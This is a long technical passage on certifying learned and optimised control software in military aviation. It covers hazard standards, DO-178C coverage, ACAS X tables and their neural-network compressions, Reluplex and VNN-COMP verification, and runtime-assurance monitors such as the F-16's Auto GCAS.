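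A planner with the same authority would get the same index as the network, but the two may differ in whether their developers can complete the tasks that index requires. Navy engineers Nagy and Sivapragasam (2021) conclude in *Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions* that completing all the index 1 tasks is probably impossible for a learned function. They recommend reducing the function's authority, but acknowledge that category 3 is hard to reach when the AI is the only component examining the data. Their questions for programmes include whether a technique other than AI would do the job. This is close to the pressure the hypothesis predicts, though the alternative could be hand-written rules as easily as a planner.

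This pressure does not amount to a ban, but if a programme leaves index 1 tasks incomplete, its manager must either pay to complete them or seek formal acceptance of a high risk. Nagy and Sivapragasam say that programme managers are under pressure to meet military requirements and are willing to accept safety risk.

The severity classes also make learned control much easier to approve on cheap aircraft, though not on an armed drone that might kill the wrong people. If the worst outcome is losing a $500,000 drone over empty sea, the hazard is marginal, and even a network with sole control has to meet only the requirements for index 3.

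Nagy (2022), in *Tips for CDRLs/requirements when acquiring/developing AI-enabled systems*, has since proposed fourteen tasks designed for AI, which developers of learned systems may be able to complete. The standard may be slow to change. DeLuca and Vega (2024), in *MIL-STD-882E*, reported that a Pentagon working group had found 62 gaps in the standard but had not yet decided whether to recommend a revision.

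### Tracing requirements and covering code

Military programmes use or adapt DO-178C, a civil standard that the US standards body RTCA published in 2011, for much of their avionics. The standard assigns software a level from A to E according to the worst failure it could contribute to, with A for catastrophic failures. Developers must then trace every requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it, and trace the code back to requirements.

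Developers also measure structural coverage, which is how much of the code their tests run. Level C requires the tests to run every statement. Level B also requires them to produce every outcome of every decision. Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), in which tests show that each condition within a decision can change the outcome by itself.

Take a requirement to turn away from any aircraft that is closing and within 2,000 metres, and otherwise to hold course. Ten lines of code can implement it, with a positive bearing meaning that the other aircraft is to the right:

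```
function turn(range, closing, bearing)
    command = HOLD
    if range < 2000 and closing then
        if bearing > 0 then
            command = LEFT
        else
            command = RIGHT
        end if
    end if
    return command
```

Two tests, one with a closing aircraft 1,500 metres to the left and one with it 1,500 metres to the right, run every statement in the code. But both would still pass if the programmer had left out the "and closing" condition. Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) needs two more tests, one with a closing aircraft at 3,000 metres and one with an aircraft at 1,500 metres that isn't closing. The last test would expose the mistake, because the faulty code would command a turn when it should hold course. All four tests would still pass if the distance limit were mistyped as 2,500 metres, so DO-178C also expects tests just either side of each boundary.

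A small neural network could replace the rule. It would take range, bearing and closing speed as inputs, and have ten hidden units, three outputs that score the possible turns, and 73 parameters in total. The program that runs it only multiplies, adds, replaces negative sums with zero and picks the highest score, so a handful of encounters would achieve full MC/DC. If someone then replaced all 73 parameters with random numbers, the same encounters would probably still give full coverage, even though the aircraft might now turn into the path of other aircraft. Tests of the network's behaviour could reveal this, but coverage would no longer help testers judge whether they have tested enough.

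Traceability fails in a similar way. The 2,000-metre limit appears in the third line of the rule, but in the network it depends on many parameters together. DO-178C allows software to load data from a separate file, but requires developers to verify that the data are correct and complete. Developers cannot verify the network's individual parameters this way because nobody knows what the correct value of each one is.

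Testers could instead record which hidden units are active. A network with three inputs and ten hidden units has at most 176 combinations of active units, and within each one its scores follow a fixed linear formula, much like a branch in ordinary code. Testers could cover all 176, but they could not trace any particular combination to a requirement. Networks that take images as input have far too many combinations to cover.

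### What is hard to certify about a planner

Engineers learn little about a planner from code coverage either. The aircraft planner runs the same scoring loop for every sequence of turns, so a few encounters exercise nearly all of its code. The planner's advantage is traceability, because engineers can link the 500-metre separation and the penalty of 1,000 to written requirements.

Timing is a weakness of the explicit planner. If scoring one sequence takes 10 microseconds, searching 729 sequences takes 7 milliseconds, and searching the 531,441 sequences for a two-minute plan takes 5.3 seconds. Engineers usually speed up such searches by abandoning partial plans that already score worse than the best plan found. That might cut a typical search to a tenth of a second, but it might save almost nothing in crowded airspace, so the safe assumption is still 5.3 seconds. Engineers could stop the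 search at a deadline and use the best plan so far, but they would then have to show that an unfinished search is good enough. The small network always does 60 multiplications, so its timing is easier to certify.

The same calculation can take different amounts of time on a modern processor. In the mailing-list exchange *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)*, Broster argued that engineers can reliably calculate the chance of missing a deadline, even when it is below one in a billion per hour. Kästner (2015) preferred to choose predictable hardware and prove a limit on execution time. Broster's argument qualifies Butler and Finelli's only for timing, since a planner can finish on time and still choose a bad plan.

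Code tests can show that the planner solves its equations correctly, but they can't show that other pilots fly straight, as its model assumes. To validate the model, engineers would have to compare its predictions with recorded flights and decide how large an error the separation margin can absorb.

Testing the planner's choices is harder than testing the ten-line rule, where the requirement specifies the right answer to every encounter. A slower program could score every sequence and confirm that the planner found the best one under the written objective. But the highest-scoring of half a million sequences might still cross a border because nobody wrote a penalty for doing so.

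### Who may approve the flight

The Department of Defense's *DoD Airworthiness Policy* (2024) requires an independent assessment of every military aircraft and an approval before flight. Under the policy, airworthiness authorities are to use MIL-HDBK-516C, the Department's *Airworthiness Certification Criteria*, for design criteria when applicable. The handbook covers crewed and uncrewed aircraft but is guidance only, so each programme works from a tailored version. The U.S. Air Force's *AWB-100A* calls this version the certification basis. It lists the criteria for that aircraft and how engineers will show that the aircraft meets them.

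An aircraft that doesn't meet an airworthiness criterion can still fly. Under the U.S. Air Force's *Airworthiness Risk Assessment and Acceptance* (2020), engineers assess whether the shortfall creates a hazard and, if so, how severe and how likely the hazard is. A catastrophic mishap is a medium risk if its probability is below one in a million per flying hour, a serious risk from there up to one in 100,000, and a high risk above that. If engineers can't calculate a probability, as will often be the case for software, they may use a verbal category such as "remote".

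In the Pentagon's usual arrangement, the programme manager can accept medium and low risks. Serious risks go to the programme executive officer, who oversees a group of programmes, and high risks go to the service's acquisition executive. MIL-STD-882E also requires a user representative to agree before anyone accepts a serious or high risk. A learned controller that misses a criterion therefore needs a senior official to accept the risk, whereas a planner that meets every criterion may not.

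The U.S. Air Force's *Using AI/Complex Functions to Support Safety Critical Functionality* (2022) advises that learned systems typically don't meet all the handbook's expectations for verifying software, and that programmes may need special architectures and tailored criteria. It describes learned systems as non-deterministic, but a network with frozen parameters normally gives the same output for the same input, so the harder problem is predicting that output in advance. The advisory contrasts these systems with software that has a finite set of pre-programmed behaviours, a description that doesn't fit a large planner very well either.

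*Bridging the Gap* (Rowanhill, Hocking and colleagues, 2023), written with the Air Force Research Laboratory, found only two criteria in the handbook's sections on system safety and software that a neural controller could not readily meet. Criterion 14.3.3 requires engineers to evaluate the software so as to eliminate hazardous events, and 15.2.3 requires them to plan how they will verify all its functions.

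The paper's solution puts a filter between the network and the aircraft. The filter passes safe commands unchanged and finds the smallest safe correction to unsafe ones by solving an optimisation problem with a written model and objective. The paper concludes that a structured argument about the filter could satisfy 15.2.3, but would satisfy 14.3.3 only for hazards that engineers had written into the filter as constraints. So certification pressure led to explicit optimisation here, but only as a safeguard around a learned controller, which still chooses where to go. Engineers must also validate the filter's model, as they would for a planner. The paper analyses an abstract design, so it doesn't show that an airworthiness authority would accept the argument for a real aircraft.

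A memorandum in the Department of the Air Force's *Airworthiness* (2024) created a separate, less demanding track for experiments. The rigour depends on the experiment's purpose and the available data. A promising experiment can move to the ordinary track later, so learned policies may fly years before they have to meet the full criteria.

### Civil standards for machine learning

SAE International and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, formed a joint committee in 2019 to write a standard covering what DO-178C lacks. The standard, ARP6983/ED-324, sets out a process for developing and certifying aircraft systems that contain machine learning. They opened a draft for comment in August 2025, according to EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025). SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that month, gave June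 2026 as the target for publication. It is unclear whether the final version had been published by early December 2026.

The first edition concentrates on supervised learning with networks that engineers train and freeze before use. The committee's taxonomy, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2024), has the same emphasis. Reinforcement learning is scheduled for later, and EUROCAE lists a separate analysis of the gaps it would leave in the standard, with a target date of June 2027.

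Civil aviation regulators have addressed AI gradually. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance covers AI that assists people or works in a team with them, and leaves more autonomous systems for later. The FAA's 2024 roadmap separates systems that stop learning before use from those that keep learning in service, and starts with the first group. Neither document binds military authorities, but military programmes often borrow civil methods.

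The civil standard and the Pentagon's testing manual both start with supervised learning. This puts a policy trained by reinforcement learning at a disadvantage compared with both planners and other learned systems. A developer could avoid part of the problem by using a planner to work out the right action in millions of encounters, then training a network to copy its answers. This training would count as supervised learning, and testers could compare the network's choices with the planner's.

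## Aircraft collision avoidance: ACAS X as an optimised table and as a neural network

The Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X) helps aircraft avoid collisions by giving advice from a table that an optimiser computes in advance. Researchers have trained neural networks to reproduce this table for uncrewed aircraft. The table and the networks do the same task with the same inputs and outputs, so they allow an unusually close comparison between explicit and learned decision-making.

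### From written rules to an optimised table

Large airliners carry an older system, TCAS, which instructs pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Its logic consists of many hand-written rules, written on the assumption that pilots respond in a standard way. Over Überlingen in Germany in 2002, one pilot followed a controller's instruction to descend even though TCAS had instructed him to climb. The other crew was descending on TCAS advice, TCAS did not reverse that advice, and the aircraft collided.

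The FAA leads the replacement programme, and MIT Lincoln Laboratory developed the new logic. In *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos (2012) argue that the old rules cope badly with unexpected pilot behaviour and would alert too often in denser traffic. They add that all the complexity of the new logic is in a table that authorities can certify, manufacturers can install and engineers can update without changing any code. So the developers preferred explicit optimisation partly because it was easier to approve, but they were comparing it with hand-written rules, not a learned policy.

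The ACAS X family includes Xa for airliners, Xu for large uncrewed aircraft and sXu for small ones. *ACAS X*, a page from the Massachusetts computing centre MGHPCC, describes all of them as using machine learning, although the optimiser works from a written model and cost function. RTCA published DO-385, the standard for Xa, in 2018 and DO-386, the standard for Xu, in 2020. Both specify lookup tables.

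Military operators need something like ACAS Xu to fly large drones in airspace shared with airliners, since nobody on board can look out for traffic. A 2014 flight test used NASA's Ikhana, a civil version of the US Air Force's MQ-9 Reaper. It is unclear how many military aircraft carry the system in service.

### Working backwards from the collision

Lincoln Laboratory models an encounter as a Markov decision process, which has four ingredients:

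- states, which describe the aircraft's relative positions and speeds and the last advisory
- actions, which are the possible advisories, including none
- probabilities for the next state, given the present state and the action
- costs, which are very high for a near mid-air collision and low for an alert or a reversed instruction

A near mid-air collision means that two aircraft come within 500 feet (152 metres) horizontally and 100 feet (30 metres) vertically. The optimiser looks for the action with the lowest expected total cost in every state, using the Bellman equation:

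V_k(s) = min over a of [ C(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V_{k−1}(s′) ]

V_k(s) is the lowest expected cost from state s with k steps left before the aircraft meet. C(s, a) is the immediate cost of action a, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that it leads to state s′. The sum runs over all possible next states. Dynamic programming starts at k = 0, where only a collision has a cost, and works backwards one step at a time, so the optimiser already has every value it needs on the right-hand side.

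Suppose height is divided into blocks, and two aircraft collide if they are in the same block when they meet. A collision carries a penalty of 1,000, and an alert carries a penalty of 50. Without an alert, the equipped aircraft drifts up one block with probability 40%, down one block with probability 40%, and otherwise keeps its height. After an alert, the pilot moves the aircraft one block in the advised direction with probability 90% and otherwise keeps the same height.

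| Steps left | Height gap | Expected cost without an alert | Expected cost with an alert | Best choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 blocks | 0.2 × 1,000 = 200 | 50 + 0.1 × 1,000 = 150 | Alert |
| 1 | 1 block | 0.4 × 1,000 = 400 | 50 | Alert |
| 2 | 0 blocks | 0.2 × 150 + 0.8 × 50 = 70 | 50 + 0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 150 = 110 | Wait |

With two steps left, waiting is the best choice, even though it doubles the chance of a collision from 1% to 2%. Waiting leads to one alert and a total penalty of 50 + 20 = 70, while alerting at once leads to two alerts and a total of 100 + 10 = 110. If the designers raise the penalty for a collision from 1,000 to 10,000, the totals become 250 for waiting and 200 for alerting, so alerting becomes the best choice. The best choice changes at a collision penalty of 5,000, which anyone with the model and the penalties can calculate before a flight.

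The real logic also delays some alerts between aircraft at nearly the same height until it is clearer which one will end up higher. According to Kochenderfer and colleagues, this surprised many people who had worked on TCAS for years. Their model may need up to 10 million states, and the number of possible trajectories through it exceeds the number of particles in the universe. The optimiser finishes in about 10 minutes on a desktop computer because it stores a value for each state instead of following each trajectory.

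In flight, tracking software estimates a range of likely states once a second. The system looks up the scores for each state, weights them by probability and issues the advisory with the best total. ACAS X is therefore an explicit planner that searches on the ground. The aircraft carries only the results, which avoids the timing problem of a planner that has to search in crowded airspace.

In simulations based partly on recorded radar data, the table reduced collision risk by 47% and alerts by 40% compared with TCAS. But it issued over a third more advisories than TCAS to aircraft approaching parallel runways, because the designers had not modelled those approaches. In a simplified version that assumed pilots always take exactly five seconds to respond, the optimal logic issued no alerts in the last five seconds before a collision, because under that assumption they could not help. A real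 pilot might react faster. The team went through six rounds of simulation, expert review and tuning to make the advice acceptable to pilots, so using an optimiser still required human judgement about what to optimise.

### Fitting the table into old avionics

The ACAS Xu table for horizontal turns has seven inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, its bearing, its heading, both speeds, the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. For each combination of inputs, the table stores a score for each of five advisories: "clear of conflict" and weak or strong turns to the left or right. Dynamic programming produced hundreds of gigabytes of scores. Engineers thinned the table by a factor of 180, leaving 600 million scores that still took up more than 2 gigabytes.

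In *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) wanted a version under 120 megabytes that could run on existing avionics. Modern computers can easily hold 2 gigabytes, but certifying new aircraft hardware is slow and expensive. Decision trees of up to 100 megabytes picked a different advisory than the table did in more than 6% of states. A neural network with about 600,000 parameters took up 2.4 megabytes and did so in 2%.

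In this case, certification pushed engineers towards a neural network, the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts. But the pressure came from the hardware rules, and the network only copies decisions an explicit planner had already made.

The researchers trained it by supervised learning on the table's scores, with a larger penalty for errors likely to change which advisory came out best. The single network took 50 times as long to run as a table lookup. They replaced it with 45 small networks, one for each combination of previous advisory and time to loss of vertical separation, which together were slightly faster than the table. They then simulated 10 million encounters with each version:

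| Version | Near mid-air collisions | Encounters with an alert | Encounters with a reversed turn |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Table | 1,472 | 67.1% | 2.7% |
| First set of 45 networks | 1,846 | 56.7% | 4.8% |
| Networks retrained without an abrupt penalty | 1,564 | 61.0% | 4.4% |
| Networks also trained with in-flight costs | 1,451 | 65.1% | 3.1% |

The first small networks caused 25% more near collisions than the table, partly because the table contained an abrupt penalty for ending an alert while the aircraft were still on course to pass close together. Networks produce smooth functions, so training blurred this jump and caused errors elsewhere. The researchers removed the penalty from the training data and added it back with ordinary code.

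Julian and colleagues also found that the networks were harder to tune than the table. Designers adjust ACAS X by having it add penalties to the scores during flight, for example to stop strong alerts from ending too early. Training had widened the gap in score between the best and second-best advisories, so these penalties changed the networks' advice less than the table's. The researchers had to include the penalties in the training.

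The final networks had 21 fewer near collisions than the table in 10 million encounters, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and they reversed their advice more often. The results are good evidence that the networks and the table perform about equally well in simulation. The networks can outperform the table they copy in some encounters because they interpolate smoothly between grid points, whereas the table uses the nearest one.

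### Turning a network into a constraint problem

Simulation could not show that the networks behave correctly in every state, and no certified safety-critical avionics had used such networks before. In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues therefore tried to prove properties of an early set of 45 ACAS Xu networks. Each network has 300 hidden units, all of them ReLUs, which leave a positive sum unchanged and replace a negative one with zero.

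The Reluplex solver proves a property by searching for a violation and finding none. For example, to check that the network never advises "clear of conflict" when an intruder is close ahead and approaching, engineers give the solver the permitted ranges for the inputs, the equations of the network, and the condition that "clear of conflict" has the best score. If no set of values satisfies all of these, the property holds for every input in the ranges. If the solver finds such a set, engineers have a specific encounter in which the network gives the wrong advice.

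All the constraints are linear except the ReLUs, and the simplex algorithm handles linear constraints efficiently. Each ReLU is linear once its input is fixed as positive or negative, but 300 units have 2^300 combinations of these cases, or about 10^90. Reluplex avoids trying them all by giving each unit two variables, one for the value before the ReLU and one for the value after it. It temporarily allows the two values to violate the ReLU relation, then corrects them one pair at a time. In the ACAS Xu experiments, it split a unit into its positive and negative cases only after five corrections had failed to make its two values consistent.

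A small network shows how this works. It has one input x and two hidden units, max(0, x) and max(0, −x), which add up to the output. The solver checks whether an input between 0 and 1 can give an output of at least 0.5. It starts with every value at zero and raises the output to 0.5. To keep the sum correct, it raises the first unit's "after" value to 0.5, which no longer matches the "before" value of 0. It then raises the "before" value to 0.5, which forces x to 0.5. The second unit now has a "before" value of −0.5 and an "after" value of 0, so every constraint holds and the solver has found a valid input, x = 0.5, without splitting any unit.

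No known method can quickly tell, for every network, whether it can reach a given output, because the problem is NP-complete. A proposed violation is easy to check by running the network on it, but finding one can be as hard as solving 3-SAT. In 3-SAT, each of n clauses lists three conditions, and a solution must assign true or false values that make at least one condition in every clause true. Katz and colleagues show how to turn any such problem into a network. If a, b and c are the conditions in a clause, with 1 for true and 0 for false, the formula 1 − max(0, 1 − (a + b + c)) gives 1 if at least one of them is true, and 0 otherwise. The results for all the clauses add up to n only if the assignment satisfies every clause, and a few extra ReLUs keep the inputs close to 0 or 1. A method that was fast for every network would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly, along with every other problem in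 NP.

### What the solver proved about ACAS Xu

Katz and colleagues tested ten properties, some on most of the networks and others on only one.

| Situation and required behaviour | Networks | Result | Solving time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Distant, much slower intruder: the cost score for "clear" stays below a limit | 45 | Proved on 41, timed out on 4 | 110 hours |
| 2. Same situation: "clear" never has the worst score | 36 | Violated on 35, proved on 1 | 23 hours |
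| 3. Intruder close ahead and approaching: never "clear" | 42 | Proved | 8 hours |
| 4. Slower intruder close ahead, moving away: never "clear" | 42 | Proved | 3 hours |
| 5. Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
| 6. Intruder sufficiently far away: "clear" | 1 | Proved | 50 hours |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | Timed out | |
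| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear" or "weak left" | 1 | Violated | 11 hours |
| 9. Intruder nearby after "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | Proved | 28 hours |
| 10. Intruder far away, in a different network: "clear" | 1 | Proved | 6 hours |

The violation of property 8 was a real fault, because the network's output differed from the table it was meant to copy. Simulations had already suggested this, and the researchers planned to retrain the network. They judged the 35 violations of property 2 acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away. They may well be right, but then the written property did not match what the engineers wanted, and they found this out only after the solver had found violations in almost every network.

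The proofs also cover less than the short descriptions suggest. Property 5 applies to intruders between 250 and 400 feet away and between about 11 and 23 degrees to the left, within set ranges of speed and heading. Its proof shows that the network advises a strong right turn in these cases, but not that the turn prevents a collision. The solver also used rounded arithmetic for speed, with checks to keep the error small, so its results are not quite a mathematical guarantee.

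### Billions of counterexamples in the table

The optimised table has faults too. *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2015) analysed a version of ACAS Xa, which issues only climb and descend advisories. The researchers identified regions in which an advisory is safe if both aircraft fly straight and the pilot complies, and used a theorem prover to prove that these regions are safe under those conditions. They then compared the regions with the table's advice at all 648,591,384,375 grid points. At about 15 billion of them, or 2.3%, the table's advice could lead to a near collision even though a safe alternative existed.

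In one case, an intruder is 4,000 feet away and 1,200 feet higher, descending at 3,000 feet a minute, while the equipped aircraft climbs at the same rate. If both continue, they cross and pass about 1,000 feet apart. The table advises the pilot not to climb, and if the pilot levels off at once, they come within 67 feet vertically about 20 seconds later. The developers traced the fault mainly to poor estimates of horizontal timing and began to improve that part of the system.

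The 2.3% is a share of grid points, counted regardless of how often aircraft reach them, so it is not a collision rate. It is also conservative, because Jeannin and colleagues rejected advice that was unsafe if followed forever, even where ACAS X would have corrected it a few seconds later, and ignored the extra costs that the system adds in flight. Their follow-up, *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (2016), accepts advice that the system can still correct in time, and it too reports unexpected behaviour.

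The 2015 check could also have missed some faults because it covered only the grid points. Between grid points, the system interpolates neighbouring scores, so an advisory can have the best score in the middle of a cell without having it at any corner. Checking the table took a theorem prover and hundreds of billions of comparisons and was still incomplete, even though a table of numbers seems like the easiest kind of software to inspect.

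These results can't show whether the table or the networks are safer, because the analysis of the table covered vertical advice for airliners, while Reluplex checked a few properties of horizontal advice for drones. The difference in repairs matters to testers, though. Engineers could trace the timing fault to a specific part of the design, but they could only retrain the network and check it again.

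### What verifiers can handle in 2026

Researchers now compare verifiers in an annual competition, VNN-COMP, which still includes the ten ACAS Xu properties. The original checks took between seconds and days, and some never finished. In the 2026 competition, verifiers had at most 116 seconds for each of the 186 combinations of network and property (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). Modern verifiers use graphics processors to calculate bounds on each unit's value, and split the problem into cases when the bounds are too loose.

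The largest network in the 2026 competition has 138 million parameters, about 10,000 times as many as an ACAS Xu network. But size alone is a poor measure of difficulty, because the easiest properties for that network let only one pixel of an image vary. Proofs for small control networks can cover a much wider range of inputs. In one set of tasks, verifiers must show that a controller stays safe from every state in a bounded region, though the states have only two to six dimensions.

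Image networks remain much harder to verify. Ladner and colleagues report results on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, for networks trained specifically to make proofs easier. One network classified 84% of the test images correctly. When every pixel could change by up to 2/255 of its brightness range, a leading verifier could prove that the answer stayed correct for only 66% of images. For a version trained to withstand changes of 8/255, the figures were 57% and 35%. Across six such networks, 5% of the checks were still unfinished after 1,000 seconds.

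The competition includes only small versions of object detectors and transformers, the architecture behind language models. The detector takes 52-by-52-pixel images, and the vision transformers have two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) called neural network verification an "open problem", and the 2026 report repeats this.

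A format released in 2026 for specifying properties of neural networks can describe more than one network at once. Developers could in principle use it to prove that a retrained collision avoidance network gives the same advice as an approved one across a range of encounters. Such a proof would reduce the retesting that learned policies need after each change.

An authority that relies on such a proof also has to trust the verifier. Two researchers using the coding agent Claude Code took two months to write vibecheck, which came second in the 2026 competition. Good verifiers are evidently becoming easier to build, but any of them may contain bugs. The competition deducts 150 points for a wrong answer and awards 10 for a right one, and some of its tasks contain hidden counterexamples to catch tools that claim false proofs.

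### Properties that nobody can write down

Faster verifiers are useful only if engineers can write the property to be checked. Engineers can do this for collision avoidance because the inputs are distances, angles and speeds. For example, the rule "turn left if an intruder is close on the right" becomes a range for each input and a condition on the network's scores. With a model of how the aircraft move, engineers can also define when the system must act. *A Method for Formal Verification of Neural Network Collision Avoidance Controller* calls a state "critical" if the aircraft can avoid the intruder in the next step, but only by taking an appropriate action now. A verifier can then check whether the network takes such an action in every critical state.

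"Identify a hostile vehicle" has no such translation. Nobody can write down what a vehicle looks like in camera images, just as nobody can for a person. Whether the vehicle is hostile may not be visible, for example if both sides use the same model of tank or if the crew is trying to surrender. Rules in words can be hard to formalise even when no images are involved. For example, the collision rules for ships refer to good seamanship.

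Researchers therefore prove substitute properties, most commonly local robustness. They start with an image that a person has labelled and prove that small changes to its pixels don't change the network's answer. The proof covers only slightly altered versions of that image, and an enemy who paints a vehicle or parks it under a tree changes the image far more than the proof allows. Another substitute covers camera movement, which is closer to what happens in the field, but in the competition's version the camera moves by amounts such as a hundredth of a millimetre.

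A third approach adds a second network that generates images from a few meaningful numbers. In one of the competition's tasks, this network generates a road scene with a vehicle at a chosen distance, and the verifier checks that the estimated distance is close to the chosen one. This property is easy to write and covers many different images. But the proof applies only to images the generator can produce, so someone still has to show that these images resemble real camera images.

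The ACAS Xu proofs avoid this problem because separate tracking software supplies the network's inputs. If that software reports the intruder on the wrong side, the network can satisfy every proved property and still turn towards the intruder. Today's tools can verify a small network that makes decisions from a few measured quantities, but not one that recognises targets. Formal verification therefore suits a learned policy fed by conventional tracking better than the more common arrangement, in which learned perception feeds a planner.

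## Auto GCAS and TaxiNet: a trusted monitor around other control software

Engineers who can't verify a learned policy can put it under runtime assurance, in which a trusted monitor overrides dangerous commands, instead of replacing it with a planner. The US Air Force already uses this design to keep F-16 pilots from flying into the ground. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has funded tests of it on a neural network that helps steer an aircraft along a runway.

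### Stopping before the wall

The idea goes back to the Simplex architecture, which Seto and colleagues named in 1998. Sha applied it to aircraft in 2001 and described it as using "simplicity to control complexity", according to Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues in *ASTM F3269*. A Simplex system has a main controller that performs well but isn't fully verified, a simple backup controller, a monitor, and a switch between the two controllers.

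Suppose a vehicle is driving towards a wall at 20 metres per second, and its brakes can slow it by 5 metres per second every second. At speed v it needs v²/10 metres to stop, which is 40 metres at this speed. Ten times a second, the monitor calculates the position and speed the vehicle would have after following the main controller's command for a tenth of a second. If the vehicle could still stop before the wall from there, the monitor allows the command. Otherwise, the backup controller brakes as hard as it can.

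| Distance to wall | Command | Distance left after 0.1 s | Stopping distance after 0.1 s | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 45 m | Accelerate at 5 m/s² | 43.0 m | 42.0 m | Allow |
| 43 m | Accelerate at 5 m/s² | 41.0 m | 42.0 m | Brake |
| 43 m | Hold speed | 41.0 m | 40.0 m | Allow |
| 41 m | Hold speed | 39.0 m | 40.0 m | Brake |

In the last row, the vehicle stops one metre from the wall. The rule works whatever the main controller commands, whether that controller is a neural network, a person or a random number generator. If the vehicle starts where it can stop in time, every allowed command keeps it in such a position, and so does braking. But the proof depends on the brakes and the distance measurement. If ice halved the braking force, the vehicle would need 80 metres to stop, and the monitor would act far too late.

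The monitor has to look ahead because a vehicle that hasn't crashed yet may already be unable to avoid crashing. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall and heading toward it at 100 miles per hour.

Switching straight from cruising to full braking is abrupt. A barrier function allows a smoother intervention. Let h be the distance that would remain after an emergency stop. With the wall d metres away, h = d − v²/10. The filter allows only commands that satisfy

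dh/dt ≥ −α × h

where dh/dt is the rate at which h changes and α is a positive constant that engineers choose. In words, the spare distance may shrink, but only in proportion to how much is left, so it can't fall below zero. The filter then picks the allowed command closest to the one that the main controller requested.

With α = 0.5 per second and a speed of 20 metres per second, the vehicle may hold its speed as long as it has at least 40 metres to spare. With 20 metres to spare it must brake at no less than 2.5 metres per second squared, and with nothing to spare it must brake at the full 5. It therefore starts slowing 80 metres from the wall, while the Simplex rule let it hold its speed until it was 41 metres away. A larger α would make the braking later and sharper.

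This kind of monitor, like the filter Rowanhill and colleagues designed for airworthiness approval, is in effect a very small explicit planner that plans only an instant ahead.

### What a monitor needs for approval

ASTM F3269 sets requirements for aircraft that use this design. As Nagarajan and colleagues explain, the monitor, the switch and the backup must all meet the assurance level required for the main controller's function. If a wrong steering command could be catastrophic, all three need the most rigorous level of development, even though the network that normally steers does not.

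Engineers must also show that, in every condition in which the main controller will operate, a monitor can detect misbehaviour and a backup can keep the aircraft safe. Where either is missing, they have to build it or forbid operation in those conditions. A learned policy that can fly at 50 metres may have to stay above 200 metres if the backup needs that much height to recover.

According to ASTM, developers can update the main controller after the first approval with few changes to that approval. This matters especially for learned policies, because retraining a network need not restart the whole process. One of the ASTM standard's worked examples is a machine-learning autopilot. However, under the Pentagon safety standard described earlier, a single monitor earns less credit when a failure could be catastrophic.

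Hobbs and colleagues advise against a monitor if a simple controller would meet the requirements or if ordinary testing gives enough confidence. A monitor adds cost, parts that can fail and ways for an attacker to get in. Engineers who follow this advice would try simple hand-written control first and use a monitored network only if that control didn't meet the requirements. This is a mild form of the preference that the hypothesis predicts, though it favours simplicity more than search.

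### Auto GCAS on the F-16

Between 1992 and 2004, US Air Force F-16 pilots flew working aircraft into the ground in 34 accidents that killed 24 people, according to an official quoted by DefenceTalk. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, was part of the response to the defence secretary's order to cut accidents by 75%. It drew on nearly three decades of research by Lockheed Martin, NASA and the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL).

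Auto GCAS has no learned parts, and the pilot is the unverified main controller. The system repeatedly predicts the path of one recovery manoeuvre, in which the aircraft rolls wings-level and then pulls up at 5g (five times the force of gravity). If that path, with a safety buffer added, meets the terrain on a stored map, the system takes control, performs the manoeuvre, and returns control once the aircraft will clear the ground. This is the same rule as in the wall example, with a pull-up instead of braking.

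The developers chose a fixed escape manoeuvre for the F-16, though they could have had the software search for the best escape route in each situation. Hobbs and colleagues give several reasons for such designs: engineers can verify the manoeuvre in advance, it needs less computing, and pilots understand it because it matches their training. Here the demand for assurance favoured a hand-written response over a planner. Auto GCAS still uses a written model to predict what will happen, but it considers only one escape manoeuvre.

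The developers ranked their requirements as "do no harm", "do not interfere" and "prevent collisions", in that order. The system must not activate during landing or aerial refuelling, or when the aircraft is too slow for the recovery manoeuvre. The pilot can interrupt a recovery, turn the system off or choose a mode with smaller buffers for low flying. Ranking collision prevention last makes sense if unnecessary activations would lead pilots to turn the system off, and one pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably do that.

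To decide when the system should step in, researchers in 1995 had pilots dive towards the ground at various angles and speeds and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. From the results, they concluded that an alert pilot would already have acted by the time less than 1.5 seconds remain before a recovery would scrape the ground, so an intervention after that point doesn't count as a nuisance. At 400 knots, an aircraft travels about 300 metres in 1.5 seconds.

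In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly 9g. His F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds while his instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover. Auto GCAS rolled the aircraft level and pulled it up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* reports that Auto GCAS has saved 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. It also estimates that the system can prevent 98% of F-16 crashes into terrain, which account for 75% of F-16 deaths. The F-35 received the system in 2019. Air Education and Training Command's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) shows that the Air Force was still maintaining it on F-16s in March 2026.

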